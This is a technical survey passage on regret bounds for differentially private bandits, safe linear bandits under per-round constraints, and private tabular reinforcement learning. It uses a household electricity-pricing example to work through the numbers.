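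| Standard deviation | Sum of 10,000 | Average of 10,000 | Sum of 1,000,000 | Average of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural noise, R = 0.5 | 50 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.0005 |
| Trusted learner, binary tree | 168 | 0.017 | 235 | 0.0002 |
| Local noise | 1,940 | 0.19 | 19,400 | 0.019 |

After a million responses the tree adds less error than the household's natural fluctuations do. Local noise still adds 39 times as much, and always will. (The tree's advantage depends on careful accounting. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* also gives a general rule for dividing ε and δ among the levels. With that rule each stored sum would need about 11 times as much noise, and the tree would be hardly better than local noise at 10,000 responses.)

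These errors translate roughly into regret if the learner loses in each round an amount proportional to its current error. Natural noise leaves an error of about 1/√t after t rounds, which adds up to about 2√T over T rounds. The tree's noise hardly grows, so it contributes an error of about 1/(εt), up to logarithms, which adds up to about (log T)/ε. Local noise contributes 1/(ε√t), which adds up to 2√T/ε. Privacy with a trusted learner therefore adds a regret term that soon becomes small compared with the main one, while local privacy multiplies the main term. Researchers took about ten years to establish how far this holds in the main bandit problems.

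### Separate arms

In a multi-armed bandit, the learner chooses among k unrelated actions, called arms, such as ten fixed tariffs. The standard algorithm, UCB, plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. If an arm's average reward is worse than the best by a gap g, UCB plays it about (log T)/g² times, which adds about (log T)/g to the regret.

Mishra and Thakurta published a private version of UCB in 2015 that keeps each arm's total reward in a binary tree. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2015) improved on it in *Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits*. One of their algorithms widens each arm's confidence bound by an explicit limit on the tree's noise. Another updates an arm's average only about once every 1/ε plays. They claimed that its regret is of order log T + 1/ε, which would mean that privacy adds only a constant to the regret.

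Sajed and Sheffet (2019), in *An Optimal Private Stochastic-MAB Algorithm Based on an Optimal Private Stopping Rule*, objected that this claim relies on the weaker form of privacy with δ > 0 and leaves out several factors of order log T. Shariff and Sheffet had already proved that with δ = 0, privacy adds regret of at least order k(log T)/ε, so the added regret cannot stay constant as T grows.

The proof compares two bandit problems. In the first, arm a is worse than the best arm by g. In the second, it is better than every other arm by g, so a learner with low regret must play it often. The problems differ only in the responses of arm a, and only a fraction g of those need to change. Privacy therefore ensures that the probability of playing arm a at most n times differs between the problems by a factor of at most about exp(6εgn). For n = (log T)/(100εg), this factor is T^0.06. In the second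 problem, the probability of so few plays is at most about T^(−1/4)/g, and multiplying this by T^0.06 still gives almost zero for large T. The learner therefore almost certainly plays arm a more than n times in the first problem too, and each play adds g to its regret.

For each arm, the lower bound on regret is the larger of (log T)/g and (log T)/ε, up to constants. With a gap g of 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the terms are 10 log T and 2 log T, so privacy does not raise the order of the regret. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 100 log T and dominates. *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (2022) refined the analysis of private bandits.

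A UCB that uses the tree cannot reach this lower bound, because the tree's noise grows with a higher power of log T. Sajed and Sheffet reached it with a simpler algorithm. It plays all remaining arms equally often, drops those that are clearly worse, and then starts again with fresh data for at least twice as long. Each response contributes to only one released average, so no tree is needed, and discarding the old data increases the regret only by a constant factor. Sajed and Sheffet admit that the gain is only logarithmic and often negligible compared with the ordinary regret, but their algorithm did much better than private UCB in experiments.

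For local noise, replacing R with √(R² + σ²) is enough. The number of plays needed to recognise a bad arm grows with the square of the noise scale, so regret grows as 1/ε², and by a factor of about 1,500 in the household example. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (2020) proved a lower bound for this model and gave algorithms that match it up to constant factors.

The replacement also works for many problems beyond those with separate arms. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Differentially Private (Contextual) Bandits Learning*, showed that one can run an ordinary algorithm as a black box on the noisy responses. For a large class of problems without contexts, this multiplies its regret by roughly 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

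### Contexts and a trusted learner

Shariff and Sheffet used an example with two actions and two contexts to prove that ordinary differential privacy makes regret grow in proportion to T when contexts are private. Suppose each household is either at home or away, a different tariff suits each case, and choosing the wrong one adds 2 to the regret. With ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, the probability of choosing the "at home" tariff can differ between the two cases by a factor of at most 1.65. If both cases are equally common, the best rule within this limit is wrong in 38 per cent of rounds, however long the learner has been running, so the regret is at least 0.75 per round.

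Under joint privacy, the learner can use the current context freely as long as it protects the data it stores. A linear learner like OFUL stores only two running sums, Σxxᵀ and Σxy, and Shariff and Sheffet keep both in one binary tree. Anything the learner computes from the noisy sums is automatically private, except for its use of the current context.

Noise in the matrix Σxxᵀ causes a new difficulty, because it can make the matrix negative in some direction, as if the learner had tried a price fewer than zero times. Shariff and Sheffet therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix that is large enough to prevent this with high probability. The noise and the shift together take the place of the regularisation νI, and the confidence radius becomes

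βₜ = R√(2 log(2/δ′) + log det Vₜ − d log ρ₁) + S√ρ₂ + γ.

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the new regularisation, and γ bounds the effect of the noise in Σxy. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the resulting confidence set contains θ in every round.

Privacy adds terms to this radius that grow like 1/√ε, because the bound ρ₂ grows like 1/ε. The regret is roughly the radius times √T, so privacy multiplies part of the regret by 1/√ε. Up to logarithms, Shariff and Sheffet's regret bound is d√T + d^(3/4)√(T/ε).

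Privacy greatly increased regret in the simulations. With five-dimensional actions, ε = 1 and a very lenient δ of 0.1, the private algorithms took up to 20 million rounds before their regret levelled off. On the same plot, the non-private algorithm's regret was too small to distinguish from zero.

*Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) still described joint privacy as multiplying regret by a factor. In the known lower bound, privacy only added a term of order d/ε, and in 2024 Azize and Basu posed the best possible rate as an open problem. *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly solved it with a regret of order d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε, in which privacy also only adds a term. This result requires contexts drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whereas Shariff and Sheffet allow an adversary to choose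 them. The bound also covers ordinary linear bandits, because a fixed set of actions is the special case where the context never changes.

The 2025 bound improves on the 2018 bound when privacy protection is strong, but it can be larger when protection is weaker because its main term grows faster with d. For d = 5 and a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2018 expression is about 9,700 at ε = 0.5 and the 2025 expression is about 25,000. At ε = 0.01, they are about 38,000 and 31,000.

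### Contexts and local noise

In the harder local model, Zheng and colleagues let each user send noisy versions of xxᵀ and xy, so the noise in the matrix grows like √T. The regularisation that keeps the matrix positive must also grow like √T, so the confidence radius grows like T^(1/4), and multiplying by √T gives regret of order T^(3/4). The full bound is (dT)^(3/4)/ε. They conjectured that this was nearly optimal, because the learner has to protect contexts as well as rewards, but they did not prove a lower bound.

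The conjecture was wrong. The first evidence against it was *Generalized Linear Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (2021), which reached the non-private rate of √T for random contexts, but only under an extra assumption. Chen and colleagues explain that the analysis needs contexts so varied that even a learner that never explores on purpose will try every direction. The bound is divided by λ, the average squared amount of data in the least-tried direction. If hardly any household has a certain feature, λ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

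In 2024 an algorithm by Li and colleagues removed the assumption of varied contexts, but its regret contains the factor (log T)^d. For a million rounds and five dimensions, this factor is about 500,000, so the T^(3/4) bound is far better in that case. Chen and Rakhlin's *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) then obtained a regret bound of √(d³T)/ε without requiring varied contexts, but its algorithm takes exponential time. A few weeks later, the efficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues achieved a bound of √(d⁵T)/ε for random contexts.

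A rare feature shows why the older methods failed. Suppose a feature is 1 in one per cent of rounds and 0 otherwise. The learner wants to estimate its effect on the response, but users add noise of σ = 19.4 to every report, including the 99 per cent that contain no information about that effect. After a million reports, the estimated effect is off by about 19.4/(0.01 × 1,000) = 1.94. This error matters only in one per cent of rounds, so its average over all rounds is 0.019, the same as for a feature that is always present. But the mean *squared* error is 0.01 × 1.94² ≈ 0.038, a hundred times as large as for the common feature. Standard regret proofs rely on the squared error and so overestimate the harm.

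Chen and colleagues work with the absolute error instead. Their method first estimates from private data how common each direction is and rescales the features accordingly. It then runs a private regression on the rescaled data to get an estimate and a confidence interval for every action. It drops any action whose interval lies wholly below another action's, then repeats the process over a period twice as long.

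The table gives the main bounds for linear contextual bandits without constants and most logarithms. Here k is the number of actions.

| Result | Whom users trust | Regret | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariff and Sheffet | Learner | d√T + d^(3/4)√(T/ε) | Arbitrary |
| Chen and colleagues | Learner | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | Random |
| Lower bound | Learner | √(dT log k) + d/ε | |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nobody | (dT)^(3/4)/ε | Arbitrary |
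| *Generalized Linear Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* | Nobody | √(dT log k)/(λε) | Random and varied |
| Chen and Rakhlin | Nobody | √(d³T)/ε | Arbitrary |
| Chen and colleagues | Nobody | √(d⁵T)/ε | Random |
| Lower bound | Nobody | d√T/ε | |

Chen and Rakhlin proved the lower bound in the last row. When contexts are private, local privacy multiplies the main term of the regret by at least 1/ε for any algorithm, rather than only adding a separate term. Their upper bound matches the lower bound up to √d and logarithmic factors.

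### Curves, and learners that act at random

The same pattern holds for the smooth response curves of the Gaussian process methods. *Differentially Private Kernelized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studied them under joint privacy. Later that year, *Differential Privacy in Kernelized Contextual Bandits via Random Projections* (Pavlovic, Salgia and Zhao, 2025) proved regret bounds of order √(γT) + γ/ε with a trusted learner and √(γT) + γ√T/ε with local noise, where γ is the information gain over T rounds. For γ = 10, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the trusted expression is 316 + 20 and the local one is 316 + 2,000. Both results assume random contexts. The algorithm projects the data onto randomly chosen directions before the private regression, which limits one person's effect on the estimate and so reduces the noise needed.

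Some learners already act at random, and two papers from 2026 try to use this randomness. Thompson sampling draws a plausible θ from a Gaussian around the estimate and plays the best action for it. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to the learner's running sum Σxy. This raises the covariance of the draw from v²A⁻¹ to v²A⁻¹ + σ²A⁻², where A is the matrix of past actions and v sets the normal amount of exploration. After n trials in each direction, the first term is of order 1/n and the second 1/n², so the privacy noise soon matters less than the exploration the learner would do anyway.

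*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, when contexts are random, an ordinary learning algorithm is already private. Policy optimisation gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. If one person's data can change these probabilities only slightly, the random choice of action can protect that person's privacy without extra noise.

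A safety limit would complicate this approach. If the learner computes its certified safe set from the raw data, one household's response can determine whether a price belongs to the set. That response can then raise the probability of offering the price from zero to a positive value, so an observer who sees the price learns something about the response. The safety test would need its own private statistics, or a margin wide enough to hide such changes.

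### Which bounds a safety test can use

Before the learner plays an action, a safety test needs an upper bound, with known constants, on the response to that action. Only some of the methods provide such a bound.

Shariff and Sheffet's confidence radius can be used to certify a price, and it holds in all rounds at once. The widened UCB of Tossou and Dimitrakakis does the same for separate arms. When users add local noise only to their responses, the older linear and kernel bounds also work once the noise scale is adjusted. Chen and colleagues prove intervals that hold for every action simultaneously, but they state the widths only up to unspecified constants and logarithms, which a coordinator would have to work out first. Their intervals also require random contexts and a policy that stays fixed while the learner collects a batch of data. The main results of Zheng and colleagues for problems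 without contexts, of Chen and Rakhlin, and of Pavlovic and colleagues bound regret, which is not enough to certify a price.

Even a valid interval may be too wide to be useful. Suppose the coordinator has tested prices on one household for 10,000 hours, half with an evening price of 0.4 and half with a night price of 0.4, and is estimating the response to an evening price of 0.6. The bound S = 1 alone determines this response to within ±0.6.

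| Protection at ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Trusted coordinator, responses private | 0.42 |
| Trusted coordinator, responses and prices private | at least 0.65 |
| Local noise on the responses | 2.1 |

The second row uses a binary tree for Σxy only. The coordinator chose the prices itself, so if they need no protection, it can leave the matrix Σxxᵀ free of noise. The radius is then the ordinary one plus a term for the tree's noise, which is about 16 here and shrinks as data accumulate. The third row uses Shariff and Sheffet's published constants. With these, the added regularisation is still more than a hundred times the information from the 10,000 hours.

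Only the trusted coordinator that protects nothing but the responses has learned something useful about the new price while keeping them private.

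## 2019 to 2024: linear bandits with safety constraints at every round

A valid confidence interval lets the coordinator check whether a price is safe, but the coordinator must still choose which prices to try next. If it only seeks reward among the prices it can already certify as safe, it may never collect the data needed to certify better ones. From 2019 onwards, several papers worked out how much regret a safety constraint at every round adds for a linear bandit with ordinary noise and no privacy.

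### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues study a learner whose actions earn an expected reward of θᵀx and must all satisfy

θᵀBx ≤ c.

The learner knows the matrix B, the constant c > 0, the noise scale R and the bounds S and K on the lengths of θ and x. After each action it sees a noisy reward, but it never measures θᵀBx. It can judge whether an action stays within the limit only because the same θ determines both the reward and the constraint. In the household example, B is the identity matrix because the load that earns money is also the load on the cable.

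Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts with a phase of pure exploration and then repeats two steps in every round.

1. *Explore.* For T′ rounds, Safe-LUCB draws random actions from the initial safe set, which contains every x for which Bx has length at most c/S.
2. *Certify.* It computes the confidence set from all the data so far and keeps the actions that satisfy the limit for every θ in that set.
3. *Choose.* Among these actions, it plays the one with the highest reward that any θ in the confidence set allows.

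Every action the learner plays is safe as long as the true θ lies in the confidence set, but bounding the regret is harder. In OFUL, which has no safety limit, the best action is always available, so the optimistic value of the action played is never below the true value of the best one. Under a limit, the best safe action x* may lie outside the certified safe set. The learner then incurs extra regret, which Amani and colleagues call the "regret of safety".

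This loss may not shrink on its own. Playing x gives information about θ in the direction of x, while the safety limit depends on θ in the direction of Bx. If the two directions differ, a learner that pursues reward can play x many times without finding out whether a larger x would be safe.

Random exploration covers every direction. Let λ₋ be the average squared size of the random actions in the direction they cover least. After enough exploration, the smallest eigenvalue of Vₜ is at least ν + λ₋T′/2 with high probability, and later rounds can only increase it. This puts a known limit on the width of every confidence interval for the constraint, whatever the learner plays afterwards. In one of the simulations, Safe-LUCB had a markedly worse order of regret without the exploration phase.

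### What the safety gap changes

The necessary length of exploration depends on the safety gap κ = c − θᵀBx*, the distance between the best safe action and the limit. The estimate for x* can be too high by one half-width of the interval, and the safety test adds another. The learner can therefore certify x* once two half-widths fit into the gap, which holds if

T′ ≥ 8K²‖B‖²β_T²/(λ₋κ²) − 2ν/λ₋,

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector. This number grows only logarithmically with T. From then on the regret of safety is gone, and Safe-LUCB's total regret is of order √T up to logarithms. Lower bounds for bandits without any safety limit already rule out slower growth.

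If the gap is zero, no finite amount of exploration is guaranteed to show that x* is safe. Exploring for T′ rounds adds regret proportional to T′. In each later round, the learner keeps a margin below the safety limit proportional to 1/√T′, which adds regret of order T/√T′ in total. The sum of the two terms is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. This bound also applies when the gap is positive but unknown to the learner.

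In a numerical example, one household has its own limit of 0.4, with two prices, signals of length at most 1, S = ν = 1, R = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.05 for the confidence set. If the household reacts weakly, with θ of length 0.3, its response cannot exceed 0.3, so the gap is 0.1. Exploring with signals of length 0.4 gives λ₋ = 0.08. Over a million rounds, a learner given the gap must explore for about 152,000 rounds, while the schedule for an unknown gap prescribes about 84,000. Over 100 million rounds, the figures are about 182,000 and 1.9 million.

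The gap depends on θ, so a learner that doesn't know θ will rarely know the gap. Amani and colleagues therefore propose a variant, GSLUCB, that computes a lower confidence bound on the gap during exploration and stops exploring once that bound is large enough. GSLUCB reduced regret in their simulation, but they did not analyse its regret separately.

If the coordinator's prices can raise the load to the limit, the best prices do so, which leaves no gap between the load and the limit. Safe-LUCB then has only a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

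### A known safe action with slack

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) achieves √T regret without requiring a gap, under different assumptions. After every action, the learner observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, which have separate unknown parameters. The learner is given one safe action x₀ and its expected cost c₀, which is below the threshold τ. The slack is τ − c₀.

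Their constraint is also weaker. The learner chooses a policy, a set of probabilities for the available actions, and only the policy's average expected cost has to be at most τ. With a threshold of 4, the learner may choose with equal probability between an action with an expected load of 6 and one with an expected load of 2, even though a load of 6 would burn out the cable.

Their algorithm, OPLB, needs no exploration phase because it increases the optimism about rewards. Suppose that the learner cannot yet certify the best policy, whose true reward is r*. It can still play a mixture of this policy and x₀. If w is the half-width of the confidence interval for the best policy, the mixture can give that policy a share of at least

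η = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w).

OPLB adds a bonus of α times the half-width to each estimated reward, so the mixture's optimistic reward is at least η(r* + (α − 1)w). With α = 1 + 2/(τ − c₀), this is never below r* if rewards lie between 0 and 1. For example, a slack τ − c₀ of 0.4 gives α = 6. With w = 0.1 and r* = 0.9, the share η is two thirds and the mixture's optimistic reward is at least 0.93. The uncertainty that keeps the best policy out of the certified set also raises its optimistic reward, which leads the learner to test it.

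The larger bonus increases regret, which is of order d√T/(τ − c₀). If the slack τ − c₀ is only 0.1, α rises to 21. When the learner doesn't know c₀, it can first play x₀ until it has a good enough estimate of the slack. With noise of scale 1, a slack of 0.1 and a million rounds in total, this takes about 22,000 to 88,000 rounds.

Pacchiano and colleagues tested a simpler version, for separate arms, on a problem with four arms. It satisfied the constraint, and its regret grew as they lowered the threshold. This version is easy to compute because it never needs to mix more than two arms, whereas the optimisation problem that OPLB solves in each round can be hard. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) later treated both constraints that must hold with high probability and those that hold in expectation. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for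 Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) describes mixing with a known safe action as a standard technique.

### Choosing a direction first

The coordinator needs every action to be safe, so it can't rely on randomising between actions. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, get √T regret under this stricter requirement. Every action x must satisfy aᵀx ≤ b, where a is unknown and b > 0 is known, and the learner sees noisy values of both the reward and aᵀx. They also assume that the learner can scale down any action, which makes x = 0 a safe action with a slack of b.

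Since the best action always lies at the edge of the safe set, the learner mainly has to find the right direction. The ROFUL algorithm first selects the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward among all actions that might be safe. It then shortens this action until it can certify that the action is safe. If the estimated constraint value is 0.38 with a confidence half-width of 0.1 and the limit is 0.4, the true value could be as high as 0.48, so ROFUL plays the action at 0.4/0.48 ≈ 83 per cent of its length.

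The fraction that ROFUL cuts off is at most proportional to its uncertainty about the action it plays, and playing that action reduces the uncertainty. These losses add up to regret of order d√T/b.

In the household example, each load reading measures both the reward and the constraint, so ROFUL's √T guarantee applies even though the gap is zero. The constants are still large. With θ changed to length 1 so that the best response reaches the limit, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 509,000 for Safe-LUCB and 287,000 for ROFUL. A coordinator that never sent a price signal would have a regret of 400,000. The actual regret of either algorithm can be much lower than its worst-case bound.

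| Algorithm | What must be safe | What the learner observes | What it must know besides S and R | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, known gap | Every action | Reward | A positive lower bound on κ | √T |
| Safe-LUCB, zero or unknown gap | Every action | Reward | An initial safe set | T^(2/3) |
| OPLB | The policy on average | Reward and cost | A safe action, usually with its cost | d√T/(τ − c₀) |
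| ROFUL | Every action | Reward and constraint value | That it can scale down any action | d√T/b |

Hutchinson and colleagues also adapted the larger bonus of OPLB to constraints on every action and compared this version with ROFUL in 30 simulated trials for each of two ranges of b. ROFUL had lower average regret when b was between 0.25 and 1. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and ROFUL's results varied more. They also proposed Safe-PE for problems with a limited number of directions and proved that its regret grows only like √(dT)/b², but ROFUL did better in a simulation with ten directions.

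### What the lower bounds show

These upper bounds multiply the ordinary regret by roughly one over the slack, τ − c₀. The known lower bound is much weaker because its safety term does not grow with T. For K separate arms, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(KT) and 1/(τ − c₀)², up to constants and for large enough T.

The proof compares two problems in which one arm has a high reward. In the first, the arm has too high a cost to be played all the time, and in the second it is safe. If the arm's costs in the two problems differ by an amount proportional to the slack τ − c₀, the learner needs about 1/(τ − c₀)² trials to tell the problems apart. The learner loses reward in the first problem if it runs those trials and in the second if it avoids them.

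With four arms, a million rounds and a slack of 0.1, the lower bound's explicit constants give a safety term of about 17, less than the 64 from ordinary learning. The upper bound for the same problem multiplies all of the ordinary regret by 21, so it is unclear how much of the factor of one over the slack is unavoidable. The lower bound also does not settle whether the T^(2/3) rate can be improved in Safe-LUCB's setting, because it applies to learners that observe costs directly and only have to meet the constraint on average.

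### Margins and corners

With a single linear limit, an uncertainty of 0.05 means staying 0.05 below the limit, but with several limits the loss also depends on the angle at which they meet. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, defined three quantities to describe this effect. In their problem, the response is a vector, such as the loads of several households. The expected response must lie in a known set D, and the reward can be any known function of that expected response that does not change too abruptly.

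- The *shrunken set* D_Δ contains the points of D that are at least a margin Δ away from everything outside D. (Δ is a distance here, not the sensitivity of a privacy mechanism.)
- The *maximum shrinkage* is the largest Δ for which D_Δ still contains a point. For a strip 0.1 wide it is 0.05.
- The *sharpness* of D at Δ is the largest distance from any point of D to the nearest point of D_Δ:

Sharp(Δ) = max over x in D of (min over y in D_Δ of ‖x − y‖).

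For a disc, sharpness is simply Δ. For a corner, suppose that two straight edges meet at an angle φ. Cutting a margin Δ off both edges moves the corner inwards along the line that halves the angle. The old corner, the new corner and the nearest point on one of the old edges form a right-angled triangle. Its angle at the old corner is φ/2 and the side opposite that angle is Δ, so the corner moves by

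Δ/sin(φ/2).

A margin of Δ therefore moves a narrow corner further than a wide one, by about 5.8Δ at 20° compared with 1.4Δ at 90°. If the best safe response lies in the corner and the reward falls by 1 per unit of distance from it, a margin of 0.05 reduces the reward by 0.07 per round at 90° and 0.29 at 20°. To bring the second loss down to 0.07, the learner needs a margin about a quarter as large, which takes about 17 times as much data.

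For sets with flat sides in m dimensions, Hutchinson and colleagues proved that sharpness is at most √m · C · Δ when distances are Euclidean. Here C is the largest condition number of any m independent constraints, and it measures how close they are to parallel. The bound is 1.4Δ for a 90° corner and 8.0Δ for a 20° corner. It is also 8.0Δ for a 160° corner, because the condition number is the same whether the edges form a narrow wedge or an almost straight line. The 160° corner actually moves by only 1.02Δ.

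The sharpness of a convex set with an interior grows at most in proportion to Δ. It can grow faster for a curved set with a cusp, such as the region between y = x² and y = −x². There the shift of the tip grows like √Δ, so a margin of 0.01 moves the tip by about 0.1.

Like Safe-LUCB, their algorithm explores at random and then chooses optimistically from the certified actions. The minimum exploration length follows Safe-LUCB's formula with the maximum shrinkage in place of κ, so the learner needs to know a lower bound on the maximum shrinkage. A strip 0.1 wide requires 100 times as much exploration as one 1 wide. When sharpness is proportional to Δ, regret is of order T^(2/3). With a cusp like the one above, their general bound gives about T^(4/5) if the learner extends the exploration phase accordingly.

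In a small test with six trials per set, they simulated three flat-sided sets with the same maximum shrinkage but different condition numbers, and the sharpness of the set affected the regret. Zibaie and colleagues later used both maximum shrinkage and sharpness for private feedback.

### Where the noise scale enters

All these algorithms use the radius βₜ, so a larger R widens the safety margin and shrinks the certified safe set. In a narrow corner, the geometry multiplies the effect of the wider margin.

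When the learner knows the gap, Safe-LUCB explores for a number of rounds proportional to R², where R is the noise level, because it has to shrink the confidence interval to a fixed width. When the learner doesn't know the gap, Safe-LUCB balances exploration against later losses, and both the length of exploration and the regret grow like (RT)^(2/3). The regret bounds of OPLB and ROFUL grow in proportion to R.

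The table uses the earlier household example, with a limit of 0.4 and a million rounds. The last column adds the privacy noise of σ = 19.4.

| Quantity | Growth with R | R = 0.5 | With privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius β_T | R | 3.9 | 113 |
| Half-width for a signal of length 1 after 152,000 rounds of exploration | R | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Exploration with a known gap of 0.1 | R² | 152,000 rounds | 129 million rounds |
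| Exploration with a zero or unknown gap | R^(2/3) | 84,000 rounds | 795,000 rounds |
| ROFUL's regret bound | R | 287,000 | 8.4 million |

With privacy noise, the version of Safe-LUCB that knows its gap would need far more exploration than the million rounds allow. The other version would spend about 80 per cent of the run exploring. Neither becomes less safe, as long as the learner includes the added noise in R.

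The papers behind OPLB and ROFUL assume the same noise scale for rewards and costs, but the two can differ if people privatise only one of the signals. Carrying separate scales through the OPLB argument gives a regret proportional to

R_reward + R_cost/(τ − c₀),

up to constants and logarithms. With a slack of 0.1, noise in the cost reports therefore counts about ten times as much as equally large noise in the reward reports. The household coordinator cannot separate the two, because it reads both the reward and the constraint from the same load.

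## 2020 to 2026: what privacy costs a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner also has to learn how each action affects the results of later ones, so it has more to estimate than a bandit learner, and each household reveals more to it. Since 2020, researchers have worked out how much reward such a learner loses to privacy. The problems they study have no safety limit, so regret here compares the learner with the best policy, safe or not, and a learner with low regret may still take harmful actions.

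The standard setting is episodic. Suppose each day the coordinator deals with a new household and sets one of A = 3 prices in each of H = 4 six-hour blocks. The state is the charge of the household's battery, which has S = 5 levels, and each block earns a reward between 0 and 1. All households follow the same unknown transition probabilities. With so few states and actions, the learner can keep a separate estimate for each combination in a table, so researchers call this the tabular case. Regret is the gap between the best policy's expected reward for the day and that of the policy used, summed over K episodes.

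### Private counts and a larger bonus

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) gave the first private algorithm for this setting with a proven regret bound. The algorithm uses joint privacy to protect a household's whole episode.

Their definition is stricter than the one Shariff and Sheffet used for bandits, because it also covers what earlier users see. Suppose a coordinator adds the same random number, 25, to every running total it publishes. Household 6 sees 27.1, and household 8, which used 0.5, sees 27.9. Together they can subtract and find that household 7 used 0.3. Later households could not do this on their own, so the scheme satisfies Shariff and Sheffet's definition but not the stricter one.

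The algorithm, PUCB, goes through these steps in every episode.

1. *Release noisy counts.* For each state s, action a and block h, the learner counts the visits n, the total reward r and the moves m(s′) to each next state s′. It keeps each count in a binary tree, as in the bandit case.
2. *Bound the noise.* With high probability, every noisy count stays within E of the true one in all episodes, where E = (3H/ε) · log((2SAH + S²AH)/β′) · (log K)^(5/2) and β′ is a small failure probability.
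3. *Compute a bonus.* The bonus is (H + 1)φ + ψ, with φ = √(2 log(K/β′)/(n − E)) for ordinary sampling error and ψ = (1 + SH)(3E/n + 2E²/n²) for the noise in the counts. If n is below 2E, the bonus is simply H.
4. *Plan backwards.* Starting from the last block, the learner estimates the value of each action as (r + Σ m(s′)V(s′))/n plus the bonus, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. It caps the result at H, the most that anyone could earn in an episode.
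5. *Act.* In each block, the learner picks the action with the highest estimate.

One household passes through only H state-action pairs in a day, so it can change just a few counts of each kind. PUCB therefore runs every counter with a privacy parameter of ε/(3H), instead of dividing ε by the example's 420 counts. The noise then grows with the length of the episode rather than the size of the table.

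As with a trusted bandit learner, sampling error adds up to a regret of order √K and the tree's noise to little more than a constant. Vietri and colleagues obtain a regret of

H²√(SAK) + S²AH³/ε,

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller privacy term. They also proved that no jointly private algorithm can do better than √(HSAK) + SAH/ε. The privacy term in the upper bound is larger by a factor of S (and some powers of H), because each value estimate adds up S noisy transition counts.

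The hidden constants and logarithms are large. For ε = 0.5, a million episodes and β′ = 0.05, E is about 154,000. The bonus stays above H until an action has about 2.5 million visits in the same state and block, so during those million days PUCB cannot rank any price below the maximum. With visits spread evenly over the table, it would take roughly 75 million days before the data began to affect its choices. (The accuracy guarantee that Vietri and colleagues quote for a single counter would make E four times as large. This doesn't change the order of their bounds, but it would matter to anyone who used E as a safety margin.)

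Privacy noise widens confidence intervals, which restricts a safe bandit learner such as Safe-LUCB to prices already known to be safe. It has the opposite effect on PUCB, which adds the interval's width to an action's estimated value. The noisier the counts, the longer PUCB keeps trying actions that turn out badly. Even after a million trials, a price that overloaded the cable and earned nothing every time would still have the highest possible estimate.

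Vietri and colleagues also bound the number of episodes in which the policy is more than α worse than the best one, though this bound doesn't limit how bad those episodes can be.

### Privacy as a one-off cost

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the main term. Their regret bound under joint privacy is

√(SAH²T) + S²AH³/ε,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, T = KH the total number of steps and ε the privacy parameter. The first term matches the lower bound for learners without any privacy, up to logarithms. In terms of episodes it is √(SAH³K), which is smaller than the H²√(SAK) of Vietri and colleagues by a factor of √H. (Qiao and Wang list PUCB's main term with a further factor of √S and attribute H²√(SAK) to a later algorithm by Chowdhury and Zhou.)

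The gain comes from a more precise bonus. Earlier private algorithms set the bonus as if the reward still to come after an action could vary as widely as possible. Qiao and Wang estimate its actual variance, which is small if, say, a half-full battery nearly always ends the block half full. Over a whole episode these variances add up to at most about H², while the worst-case assumption gives a bound of H³.

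To estimate a variance from private data, the learner needs transition probabilities that are non-negative and sum to 1. If the noisy count of visits is 100 and the noisy counts of moves to three next states are −40, 90 and 70, the estimated probabilities are −0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. These sum to 1.2, and a variance computed from them can be negative. Qiao and Wang adjust the noisy counts so that they always give a valid probability distribution, and the adjustment leaves the error at the same order.

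The privacy term stops dominating the regret bound once ε exceeds S^1.5 · A^0.5 · H²/√T. In the household example with ε = 0.5, this takes about 96,000 days. After that, based on the bound's main factors, the extra regret from privacy is a shrinking share of the total.

### Local privacy and hidden contexts

In the local model, the coordinator is not allowed to see the battery's state. It sends the household a complete policy, and the household's device follows it for a day and then returns a randomised summary. Garcelon and colleagues introduced this model for tabular reinforcement learning in 2021. Their upper bound contains the term H³S²A√K/ε, so privacy multiplies the part of the regret that grows with √K. Qiao and Wang's method improves only the non-private part of the bound in the local model.

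Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, narrowed the range between the upper and lower bounds. He starts with episodes of a single step, which turns the problem into a contextual bandit with S contexts. For ε up to 1, he proved that every locally private learner can face a regret of order

S√(AK)/ε,

and that a suitable algorithm achieves this up to a factor of √(log A). Without privacy, the regret is of order √(SAK), so privacy multiplies it by √S/ε. If the contexts were public and only the rewards private, the factor would be 1/ε, the same as for a bandit with SA separate arms.

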